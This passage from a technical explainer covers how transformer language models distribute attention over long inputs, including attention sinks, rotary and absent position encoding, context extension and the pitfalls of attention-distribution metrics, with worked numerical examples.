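# How language models spread attention over long inputs: attention sinks, rotary position encoding and models without position encoding

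## Background: attention, position encoding and the attention sink

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each attention head in these layers gives every token up to and including the current one a share of attention between 0 and 1. The shares sum to one whether the input is a single sentence or the hundreds of thousands of tokens that current models accept. Models fail on long inputs in ways they don't on short ones, most plainly when they miss a fact far back in the text. To find the cause, researchers have measured how heads distribute their attention. They repeatedly suspect the method by which a model encodes each token's position, and the tendency of many heads to put much of their attention on the first token of the input,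 whatever that token is.

### How a head divides its attention

The transformer dates from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. In their design an attention head multiplies each token's current representation by learned matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each available token, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It turns these scores into weights, and its output is the weighted sum of the values. For all tokens at once,

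$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with the width of the head. The score after this division is the logit. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the attention weight on token $i$ is $a_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$.

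Suppose a head with $d_k = 4$ is processing the last token of a four-token input, and the dot products are 6, 0, 2 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$ gives logits of 3, 0, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 1, 2.7 and 2.7, which sum to 26.5, so the attention weights are about 0.76, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10. The first token's logit is only 2 higher than the third's, but its weight is more than seven times as large. The weights depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from all four would not change them.

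A model that learns by predicting the next token must not use later tokens. When the same head processes the second token, a causal mask therefore sets the logits of the third and fourth to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then passes their combined result through a small network that processes each token separately. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and stacked six layers. From the second layer on, a token's representation contains information from other tokens. A fact can therefore reach the end of the input in several steps, and the weights of any one head show only one of them.

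### Position as rotation

The attention formula has no term for a token's position. If two earlier tokens swap positions, each keeping its key and value, the weighted sum stays the same. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a vector of sines and cosines to each token's representation before the first layer. Most large models now use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead, which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced.

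RoPE takes the coordinates of a query or key two at a time, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns that point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position $m$, pair number $d$ turns by $m\theta_d$. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the frequencies as

$$\theta_d = b^{-2d/D}$$

with $D$ the number of coordinates in the head and $b$ a constant, the base frequency, which is 10,000 in the original design.

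Although each vector turns according to its absolute position, the score depends only on distance. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, derive this for a single pair. Write $R(\alpha)$ for a rotation by the angle $\alpha$, and put the query $q$ at position $t$ and the key $k$ at position $i$:

$$\big(R(t\theta)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(i\theta)\,k\big) = q^{\top}R(t\theta)^{\top}R(i\theta)\,k = q^{\top}R\big((i-t)\theta\big)\,k$$

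Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation. Rotating back by $t\theta$ and then forward by $i\theta$ is the same as rotating once by $(i-t)\theta$, so a query at position 10 and a key at position 7 get the same score as the same two vectors at positions 1,010 and 1,007. The full score is the sum of these terms over all pairs of coordinates.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. The wavelength of pair $d$, the number of tokens it takes to complete a full turn, is $\lambda_d = 2\pi/\theta_d = 2\pi b^{2d/D}$. In a head with 128 coordinates and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn in about seven tokens and the slowest in about 62,800. Meta trained Llama 2, an open model that many of these studies use, on inputs of 4,096 tokens. Over that length, the slowest pair turns by only 23 degrees, and more than a quarter of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. A larger base slows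 the slow pairs further. With the base of one million that Meta chose for Code Llama, the slowest pair takes more than six million tokens to complete a turn.

This matters when the input is longer than the training length. During training, a fast pair passes through every angle many times, but a slow pair covers only a short arc, so a longer input turns it to angles that never occurred in training. *MrRoPE* (2026), building on an observation by Liu and colleagues, treats these undertrained pairs as the main cause of extrapolation errors and abnormal attention scores. Peng and colleagues presume that the network could also get absolute position from a pair that has not completed a full turn, because every token then stands at a unique angle to the first token. They don't demonstrate this, but if they are right, RoPE is a purely relative encoding only in its fast pairs.

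### Order without position encoding

A model with no position encoding (NoPE) omits the rotation, so its logit is the scaled dot product of query and key, with no term for position or distance. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) showed that such models train surprisingly well. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the approach its usual name a year later.

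Models without position encoding can still work out token positions because of the causal mask. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that without the mask, the output at one position stays the same however the other tokens are reordered. With the mask, order matters because each token has a different number of predecessors. Kazemnejad and colleagues use this in a proof by construction. They give every token the same key, so the head at position $t$ spreads its attention evenly, with weight $1/t$ on each of the first $t$ tokens. They set the value to 1 for the marker that opens the text and 0 for every other token. The head's output is then $1/t$, which is 1 at the first position, 0.5 at the second and 0.33 at the third. This puts each token's position into its representation, and later layers can compare two of these numbers to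 get the distance between tokens.

That proves suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The signal also weakens at later positions, with the output falling by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but only about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

Haviv and colleagues' experiments suggest that models do learn something of this kind in training. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on inputs of 1,024 tokens and compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The model without position encoding scored 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi, a method that lowers each logit in proportion to distance. They then trained a small classifier to predict a token's position from the model's internal representations. It worked within four layers and was accurate near the start of the input but less precise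 further on. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the model's loss from about 4 to about 11, so the model was using the order it had inferred. The most persuasive evidence is the control, in which removing position encoding from models that fill in masked words, and so have no causal mask, raised perplexity from about 4 to 147.

That comparison did not include RoPE. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compared RoPE with NoPE and found that RoPE performed better throughout training. The paper's explanation is that both kinds of model can represent position, but attention heads without an explicit position signal develop preferences for particular positions at a bounded rate, while RoPE provides a strong positional bias from the start.

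This blurring with length occurs, at least in an untrained network, because a head with even attention averages almost the same tokens at nearby positions. As Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, the averages at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99% of their terms. Hybrid models get around this by combining NoPE layers with other kinds, such as sliding-window attention layers, which cover only a fixed number of recent tokens and so keep nearby positions distinguishable at any length.

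Models that use RoPE in only some layers are now common. Sebastian Raschka, who catalogues model designs, notes that SmolLM3 omits RoPE in every fourth layer, and that other recent models keep it in their sliding-window layers and drop it where attention spans the whole input. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no RoPE at all, and Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that, as far as he can tell, it is the first frontier-level model without it. Kimi K3 still differs from pure NoPE models, such as those Haviv and colleagues trained, in which the causal mask is the only source of order. Three of every four attention layers in Kimi K3 are recurrent, meaning that they update a running state token by token. SGLang, a project that builds software for running language models, explains that position comes implicitly from this recurrence.

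### The attention sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted chatbots to run indefinitely on limited memory. The obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of recent tokens, but they found that models collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out. To see why, they averaged the attention logits of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the first two layers, recent tokens received more attention, but in the layers above, heads attended heavily to the first token. Xiao and colleagues used the name attention sinks for tokens that receive a large share of attention although their meaning is of little use for the prediction. Position seems to matter more than content, since models worked almost as well when line breaks replaced the first four tokens.

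Their explanation starts from the fact that the weights must sum to one. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the four-token example gives −7, −10, −9 and −9. Every key is now a poor match for the query, yet the weights are still 0.76, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10. A softmax head must therefore assign its full weight even when no earlier token is relevant, and it disrupts the output least by putting that weight on a token whose value vector adds little. The first tokens are convenient for this because the causal mask leaves them available to every later token, though training experiments have since tested fuller accounts of why sinks form. Xiao and colleagues also discuss a softmax variant that adds 1 to the denominator. With the lowered logits, its four weights would total about 0.001.

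*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sink as a null operation, a default for heads that have nothing to retrieve. When a head does retrieve something, it shifts weight from the sink to the matching key. A large average sink mass is therefore poor evidence that a model makes little use of distant text. A head may attend mainly to the first token for thousands of steps, then move most of its weight to the relevant sentence at the one step where the answer depends on it.

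### Longer inputs, and tests of them

We can run a model on inputs longer than those it trained on without changing its weights or position encoding. Or we can first extend its context by changing the RoPE frequencies, training it further on longer inputs, or both.

Position interpolation, the simplest way to change the frequencies, slows every pair by the same factor so that the longer input fits within the range of angles covered in training. This makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN, the method of Peng and colleagues, leaves the fast pairs unchanged. For Llama models, these are the pairs that turn more than 32 times within the original length. YaRN slows pairs that turn less than once by the full factor, and those in between by an intermediate amount. It also multiplies all logits by a constant, about 1.8 for a 32-fold extension, which concentrates the attention weights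 on the highest-scoring tokens.

The two ways often occur together. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the pretraining length, the length used in later training on longer inputs, and a still longer length at test time. Peng and colleagues' 128,000-token version of Llama 2 has all three, since it was pretrained at 4,096 tokens, trained further on segments of about 64,000, and then run at 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, its context had been extended and it was also past its training length. Xiao and colleagues warn that success at either task does not guarantee that a model makes good use of a long text.

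The usual check on that is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt popularised in 2023. The tester places one fact in a long document, asks the model for it, and varies the length of the document and how far down the fact appears. In the slides for the test, *LLM Context Length Testing*, GPT-4's recall began to fall in long documents when the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way down.

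*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test, with 13 synthetic tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some tasks add decoy needles or ask for several needles at once; others require a model to follow a chain of variable assignments, find the most frequent words, or answer questions amid irrelevant paragraphs. The paper tested 17 models with claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens. Nearly all were close to perfect on the plain needle test, but at 32,000 tokens only half stayed above the pass mark, which was Llama-2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens.

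Those models are old now, but the tests are still in use, and they score only the answer. When a model misses a distant fact, its heads may have given the needle almost no weight, or they may have found it and later layers failed to use it. Even in the first case, RoPE may not be the cause, because softmax divides the same total weight among more tokens as the input grows, with or without position encoding.

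## How the distribution of attention is measured

A long input produces billions of attention weights, so researchers reduce them to a few summary numbers. They have about ten ways to do this, which can give conflicting results for the same head.

In an invented example, an attention head is processing the last token of a question. The answer is in an earlier ten-token sentence, which we call the evidence, and most of the remaining input is filler. The head gives each filler token a logit of 0, each of the question's twenty tokens about 2.3, each evidence token about 4.4 and the first token of the input about 7.6. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 1, 10, 80 and 2,000. We run the head on 1,000 tokens and then on 16,000, where all the extra tokens are filler. The exponentials sum to 3,969 in the short input and 18,969 in the long one. Dividing each token's exponential by the sum for that input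 gives its attention weight.

| Tokens | $e^{\text{logit}}$ of each | Attention mass at 1,000 tokens | Attention mass at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2,000 | 0.504 | 0.105 |
| Evidence (10 tokens) | 80 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
| Question (20 tokens) | 10 | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| Filler (969 or 15,969 tokens) | 1 | 0.244 | 0.842 |

The head gives each kind of token the same score as before, so the difference between the last two columns comes entirely from the added filler.

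### Attention mass

The simplest measure adds up the weights over a segment $S$ of the input. If $a_{t,i}$ is the weight that the query at position $t$ gives to token $i$, then

$$m_S(t)=\sum_{i\in S}a_{t,i}$$

Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, use this measure to compare RoPE and NoPE models on a needle test. They divide the input into four segments: the first ten tokens, the needle, the question and completion at the end, and everything else. They then average each segment's attention mass over heads, layers and samples.

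The four masses sum to one, so a segment that gets longer takes mass from the others. In the invented head, filler goes from 0.24 to 0.84 although each filler token has the same logit as before. One correction is to divide a segment's mass by its share of the tokens, which is the mass it would get if attention were even. The evidence makes up 1% of the short input and 0.0625% of the long one, so it gets 20 times its even share at 1,000 tokens and 67 times at 16,000. The evidence has lost four fifths of its mass, yet the corrected figure makes the head look three times as selective. At both lengths, an evidence token gets exactly 80 times the weight of a filler token. Because the head's output is a weighted sum, mass is the better guide to what reaches it. The ratio between two tokens' weights is a better measure of how well the head distinguishes them.

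Sink mass is the mass on the first token, usually averaged over many queries. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, include it in SinkProbe, their set of diagnostics for long-context models. They define it as

$$\sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{a^{(j)}_{2,1}+a^{(j)}_{3,1}+\dots+a^{(j)}_{T,1}}{T-1}$$

where $j$ runs over all $N$ heads in the layers with softmax attention, and $T$ is the input length. The fraction is one head's average weight on the first token. It starts with the second token's query because the first can attend only to itself.

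*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the percentage of heads whose weight on the first token, averaged over all queries, exceeds 0.3. A few extreme heads can't dominate this percentage, but a head whose average falls from 0.31 to 0.29 is no longer counted. The invented head, judged on its one query, would count as a sink head at 1,000 tokens but not at 16,000. Gu and colleagues found that the percentage fell as inputs got longer, so they fixed the length at 64 tokens when comparing models. This makes the comparisons fair, but readers can learn little about long inputs from the resulting figures.

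For the evidence, an average over all heads is a poor choice, because most heads do other work. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, first runs the test without filler and picks the eight heads that give the evidence the most attention. The measure is then those heads' average mass on the evidence tokens $E$ from the final token of the full input:

$$a^{*}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\sum_{i\in E}a^{(h)}_{T,i}$$

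This leaves out the irrelevant heads, but also any head that retrieves the evidence only in long inputs. $a^*$ is likely to fall somewhat regardless of the cause, since the eight heads are the ones that scored highest in the short version. Yinuo Liu also doesn't remove the sink, so $a^*$ can fall simply because more attention goes to the sink.

Evidence may also get attention simply because of its position. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, correct for such biases when they rank passages by attention mass. They run the model a second time with "N/A" in place of the question, and subtract each passage's mass in that run from its mass in the first.

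### Entropy and the number of tokens attended to

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, regardless of where:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\log a_i$$

The entropy of an attention distribution is zero when one token gets all the attention and $\log n$ when all $n$ tokens get the same amount. Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Raising 2 to the entropy in bits gives the effective number of tokens, which is how many tokens would produce the same entropy if attention were spread evenly over them.

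For an input of 1,000 tokens, the invented head has an entropy of 3.46 nats (4.99 bits), equivalent to 32 effective tokens. For 16,000 tokens, the entropy is 8.84 nats (12.75 bits), equivalent to about 6,900 effective tokens. The effective number is only a convenient way to express the entropy. In the short input, one token has half the attention and 969 others share a quarter, so no group of 32 tokens stands out.

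*Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) reports entropy in bits, and SinkProbe reports it in nats. Confusing the two causes large errors. For example, reading the 8.84 nats as bits would give 458 effective tokens instead of 6,900.

Since the maximum entropy grows with length, some researchers divide by it and report $H/\log n$, which runs from 0 to 1 and has no unit. For the invented head, this rises from 0.50 to 0.91. Normalised entropy can also mislead, because it can fall when a head still attends to the same number of tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives $\log k/\log n$ as the normalised entropy of a head that spreads its attention over $k$ of $n$ tokens. A head that always attends evenly to 100 tokens would thus go from 0.67 at 1,000 tokens to 0.48 at 16,000, although its raw entropy is unchanged.

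No version of entropy depends on which tokens get the attention. A head with 99% of its attention on the sink can have the same entropy as one with 99% on the answer. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) points out that low entropy therefore doesn't show that a head has found anything relevant. Rizwan and colleagues report entropy alongside sink mass because entropy also falls when the sink is on a token other than the first, while sink mass stays low.

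*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* adds a more concrete measure of concentration, the share of attention on the $n$ most-attended tokens. For the invented head, the top eleven tokens receive 0.71 of the attention in the short input and 0.15 in the long one. The tokens have to be sorted within each head before any averaging over heads, since each head has its own top tokens.

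To compare two whole patterns, $P$ and $Q$, researchers can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far each pattern lies from their average $M=(P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical patterns and $\ln 2$ (about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit) for patterns with no attended token in common. Both patterns must cover the same items. The invented head's two patterns have different numbers of tokens, so we first group the tokens into the four rows of the table, which gives a divergence of 0.19 nats. The divergence measures only the size of a difference, so we can't use it to tell whether a model has become better or worse at attending to the evidence.

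Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, use this divergence to compare the average attention patterns of models with different RoPE settings. They report values as high as 2.57, which is impossible in either unit, and give no scaling factor. If they multiplied every value by the same constant, the order of the settings still holds, but the size of the values has no clear meaning.

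### Top-ranked tokens and retrieval heads

Other measures test whether the evidence ranks high among the tokens, whatever its weight. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) calculates a top-$k$ hit rate, which is how often the position to retrieve is among the $k$ tokens with the highest weights. In the invented head, the evidence tokens rank second to eleventh at both lengths. With $k=64$ the head always scores a hit, even though the evidence has lost four fifths of its mass, and with $k=1$ it always misses because the sink ranks first. The hit rate therefore shows whether a head can still locate the evidence, but not whether the attention there has become too weak to matter.

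The original test for retrieval heads is stricter. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, watch each head while the model writes out the needle. A head copies a token if its most-attended token is in the needle and is the same token that the model is producing at that moment. Its retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copies:

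$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied. They average the score over about 600 tests per model, with three needles, twenty lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten depths. Heads above 0.1 count as retrieval heads, and only 3% to 6% of heads qualify.

A head that gives 0.30 to the needle token and 0.31 to the sink gets no credit under this rule. Nor does one that retrieves a passage by its meaning without copying any words, which is Zhang and colleagues' main objection. They score heads by attention mass instead, averaged over the tokens of the question $q$ and summed over the relevant passages $D^*$:

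$$\mathrm{QRscore}_h=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{i\in D^{*}}a^{(h)}_{t,i}$$

When the heads of Llama-3.1-8B are ranked by each score, the two top-32 lists share only eight heads. Liu and colleagues use a third definition, in which a retrieval head preserves distant tokens in addition to the sink and the most recent tokens, and they count scores of 0.001 or more as high. Percentages of retrieval heads from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers share a definition.

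### Taking the measurements

The kind of text can greatly affect the measurement. For Mistral-7B, Gu and colleagues counted 97% of heads as sink heads on natural text, 75% on random tokens and none when one token repeated throughout. The subject of the natural text made almost no difference. Some papers combine measurements from different texts. Liu and colleagues plot each head's entropy against its hit rate, but they measure entropy on books and hit rate on a synthetic retrieval task.

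Inputs used to compare attention at different lengths should differ only in length. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) takes the last 8,000 tokens of a passage, then the last 64,000 tokens of the same passage, and so on, for 100 passages. Longer inputs only add earlier text, and the final 16 tokens are the queries at every length.

A needle placed halfway through the input, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, is 4,000 tokens from the end of an 8,000-token input and 64,000 tokens from the end of a 128,000-token input. Any change in its attention mass therefore combines the effects of more competing tokens and greater distance. An experimenter can separate the two by adding text only before the needle, which keeps its distance from the end fixed. Yinuo Liu instead holds length and position fixed and changes only the content of the filler.

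Researchers use the final token of the prompt, all the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer as query tokens. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* uses the queries that predict the first three tokens of the correct answer, and supplies that answer so that every model processes the same text. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, measured attention to the needle both at the end of the prompt and while the model wrote its answer. The architectures they compared differed in this attention at the end of the prompt, but hardly at all during the answer.

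**Recording.** At 128,000 tokens, a single head's full matrix of weights has 16 billion entries and takes 33 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with 1,024 heads would need 33 terabytes. If the measure needs only a few queries, we can store just their rows. For measures that need every query, there is a shortcut. FlashAttention, the standard way of computing attention on graphics chips, works through the matrix in blocks and never stores it. It does keep one number per query, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, $\mathrm{LSE}=\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Since $a_i=e^{s_i-\mathrm{LSE}}$, the logarithm of a weight is $s_i-\mathrm{LSE}$, and the entropy becomes

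$$H=-\sum_i a_i\,(s_i-\mathrm{LSE})=\mathrm{LSE}-\sum_i a_i s_i$$

For the invented head at 1,000 tokens, this is $8.29-4.83=3.46$ nats. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) calculates the second term as a running total during the normal pass, so computing the entropy takes almost no extra memory.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) sorts measures by how many logits they require beyond that pass. Running totals like this one require none. The weight on the first token requires one extra logit per query, which is enough to calculate the weight using the LSE. Other measures require every logit a second time, and the most demanding require storing a block of the matrix. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) shows how to add up the attention each token receives from all queries, again block by block.

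Testing a model on more texts reduces the noise in its measurement, but only training the same design again can show whether the result repeats. Rizwan and colleagues trained their small softmax model three times with different random seeds and got sink masses of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. The average, 0.316, isn't close to any of the three. A researcher who compares two architectures with one training run each could easily mistake this kind of variation for an effect of the design.

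### A sink that shrinks or grows with length

The same model shows that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. It has about one million parameters and eight layers of softmax attention with RoPE. Rizwan and colleagues trained it on inputs of 96 tokens and measured its sink mass on inputs of up to 768. They also compared the sink mass with an even share, which they took to be $1/T$.

| Length in tokens | Sink mass | Multiple of $1/T$ | Multiple of the even share under a causal mask |
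|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.316 | 30 | 7 |
| 192 | 0.239 | 46 | 9 |
| 384 | 0.183 | 70 | 13 |
| 768 | 0.126 | 97 | 16 |

Sink mass, the share of attention that goes to the sink, falls by more than half as inputs get longer. Rizwan and colleagues attribute most of that fall to each query dividing the same total attention among more tokens. They prefer to divide the sink's share by the share each token would get if attention were spread evenly, and they conclude from this ratio that the sink gets worse with length.

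Their even share is too low, however, because sink mass averages over all queries from the second token on. A query at position $t$ can attend to only $t$ tokens, so its even share is $1/t$. Averaged over the queries, the even share is 0.044 at 96 tokens and 0.008 at 768. These values give the smaller multiples in the last column, which still rise, but only about twofold.

Even the corrected rise doesn't show that the sink gets worse, because the multiple can rise while a head's preference for the first token stays the same. With the same logits at both lengths, the invented head gives its first token 504 times an even share of attention at 1,000 tokens and 1,687 times at 16,000, even though the token's attention mass falls. Testing whether the preference has changed would require comparing the first token's logit with those of ordinary tokens, and SinkProbe doesn't report logits.

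Studies also differ in how many tokens they count as the sink. SinkProbe counts one, Yang and colleagues count ten, and Bertsch and colleagues count a hundred. The choice hardly matters for the invented head, because its first token dominates. But a head that spread its attention evenly would put 10% on the first hundred tokens of a 1,000-token input and 0.3% at 32,000 tokens, so under the widest definition it would seem to have a modest sink that disappears as the input grows. A narrow definition misses a sink that falls on a full stop or line break further on. Bertsch and colleagues also count from the start of the visible text. In a layer with sliding-window attention, this is the start of the window, where Gu and colleagues typically found no sink once the real first token had left it.

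### What averages hide

Most published figures are averages over hundreds of heads, which can hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and ten of them retrieve the evidence. If the share of attention those ten heads place on the evidence falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the model may lose the answer, but the average over all heads falls by only 0.004. A harmless drop of 0.004 in every head would give the same figure. This is a realistic concern because so few heads pass Wu and colleagues' test. Layers also vary. In the SinkProbe model at 96 tokens, the layer with the largest sink has a sink mass of 0.633, twice the average.

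Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If half the heads gain two nats of entropy in a longer input and half lose two, the average stays the same. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* therefore takes the absolute difference from the 8,000-token entropy for each head and query before averaging. This shows that the heads changed, but not whether their entropy rose or fell.

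Measured entropy also depends on whether we average over heads before or after computing it. If 1,024 heads each put all their attention on a different token, every head has an entropy of zero, so their average entropy is zero. If we average the attention patterns first, we get even attention over 1,024 tokens, which has an entropy of 10 bits. The entropy of the average is never lower than the average of the entropies, and the gap grows as the heads differ more. Zhong and colleagues average entropy over the tokens that a model generates, but their published algorithm takes a single distribution for each token and doesn't specify how to combine the heads and layers into it.

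The average effective number of tokens also depends on whether heads are averaged before or after converting from entropy. If one head attends to a single token and another attends evenly to 10,000, the average of their effective numbers is about 5,000. Averaging their entropies first and then converting the result to an effective number gives 100.

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20. This adds a vector of length 2 to the output, twice the length that a value vector of length 1 would add with a weight of 1. The example is realistic because tokens that receive little attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than the rest.

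*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring $\lVert a_i f(x_i)\rVert$ instead, the length of the transformed vector multiplied by its attention weight. The two measures differ most for the sink. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than average. At 1,000 tokens, the sink in the invented head receives two and a half times as much attention as the evidence. If its value vector were a tenth as long as the others, it would contribute 0.05 to the output, compared with up to 0.20 from the evidence.

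The contribution of a group of tokens to the output depends on the directions of their value vectors as well as their lengths, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. At 16,000 tokens, filler has twenty times the attention mass of the ten evidence tokens. Suppose all value vectors had length 1, with those of the filler pointing in random directions and those of the evidence pointing the same way. The filler's total contribution would then have a length of about 0.007, and the evidence's would have a length of 0.042. Real value vectors aren't random, so they cancel less completely, but a large attention mass on filler still doesn't necessarily mean that filler dominates the output.

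### Layers without attention weights

Many hybrid models contain layers of linear attention, which have no softmax and no weights that sum to one. Rizwan and colleagues treat sink mass as undefined in these layers, so for Kimi K3, where 69 of the 93 layers are linear, they would measure it only in the other 24. A hybrid's sink mass measured this way describes a minority of its layers and isn't fully comparable with that of a model that uses softmax throughout.

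Liu and colleagues found a way to include the linear layers. In softmax attention the output is $o_t=\sum_s a_{t,s}v_s$, so a small change in the value vector $v_s$ changes the output by $a_{t,s}$ times as much. In other words, the weight is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to that value:

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial v_s}=a_{t,s}I,\qquad \left\lVert\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial v_s}\right\rVert_2=a_{t,s}$$

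Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A derivative like this exists for any layer that computes an output from value vectors, with or without softmax. Liu, He and Qiu calculate its norm for each earlier token and divide each norm by the sum of the norms, so the results add up to one. They can then apply entropy and hit rates as usual.

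A simple linear layer shows what this involves. It keeps a matrix $S_t$ as its running state. At each token it shrinks the old state by a set of decay factors $d_t$, adds the product of the new key and value, and reads the result with the query:

$$S_t=\mathrm{Diag}(d_t)\,S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t^{\top}q_t$$

Writing out the state as a sum over all earlier tokens gives

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}c_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad c_{t,s}=q_t^{\top}\,\mathrm{Diag}(d_{s+1}\cdots d_t)\,k_s$$

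with the decay factors multiplied coordinate by coordinate. The coefficient $c_{t,s}$ plays the part of the attention weight. It is large when query and key match and little has decayed since token $s$. The derivative is $c_{t,s}I$, its norm is $|c_{t,s}|$, and token $s$ gets the share $|c_{t,s}|/\sum_r|c_{t,r}|$. For attention that scores each key separately and simply omits the normalisation, this gives the same numbers as the proxy weights that Gu and colleagues had used two years earlier. The derivative extends the idea to layers with a decaying state.

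Sparse attention needs a different correction. When a layer assigns weights first to chunks of text and then to the tokens within each chunk, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* multiplies each token's weight by its chunk's weight to get the token's overall weight.

The extended shares leave out the sign and overall size of the coefficients, so they don't mean quite the same as softmax weights. Coefficients of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 become shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a token whose value the layer subtracts counts as much as one whose value it adds. Coefficients a hundred times smaller give the same shares, although the layer then outputs almost nothing. When a softmax head has nothing to retrieve, the distribution shows a large sink. A linear layer can return a small output instead, which the shares don't show because the coefficients are divided by the sum of their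 absolute values.

Liu and colleagues also divide their entropies by the logarithm of the length. The result falls in linear layers as inputs grow, and they infer that these layers become more concentrated. But it would also fall in a layer that kept attending to a fixed number of tokens, like the head with 100 tokens above, so the raw entropy is needed to distinguish the two cases.

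## Theory: what softmax does to a relevant token as the input grows

The hypothetical head's attention to the evidence fell by four fifths, although none of its logits changed. Softmax alone can therefore weaken a head's access to a distant fact. The size of this effect depends on how far the relevant token's logit is above the others and on how many other tokens there are.

### One relevant token among equal distractors

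Suppose that one of $n$ tokens is relevant and that the other $n-1$, the distractors, all have the same logit. Only differences between logits matter, so we can set the distractors' logits to 0 and the relevant token's logit to $D$. Its attention weight is then

$$a=\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+n-1}$$

With $D=10$, $e^D$ is about 22,026, so the relevant token gets the same weight as 22,026 distractors combined. Its weight is 0.73 at 8,000 tokens, 0.15 at 128,000 and 0.02 at one million.

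Solving the equation for $D$ gives the gap that a head needs to hold the weight at a fixed value $a$:

$$D=\log(n-1)+\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The second term doesn't depend on length, so the gap has to grow with $\log n$, by about 0.69 each time the input doubles. As the input grows from 8,000 tokens to one million, raising the gap from 10 to 14.8 keeps the weight at 0.73.

Many heads also have a sink. If the sink's logit is $S$ above the distractors, the denominator becomes $e^D+e^S+n-2$. The table shows the effect of a sink with $S=11$.

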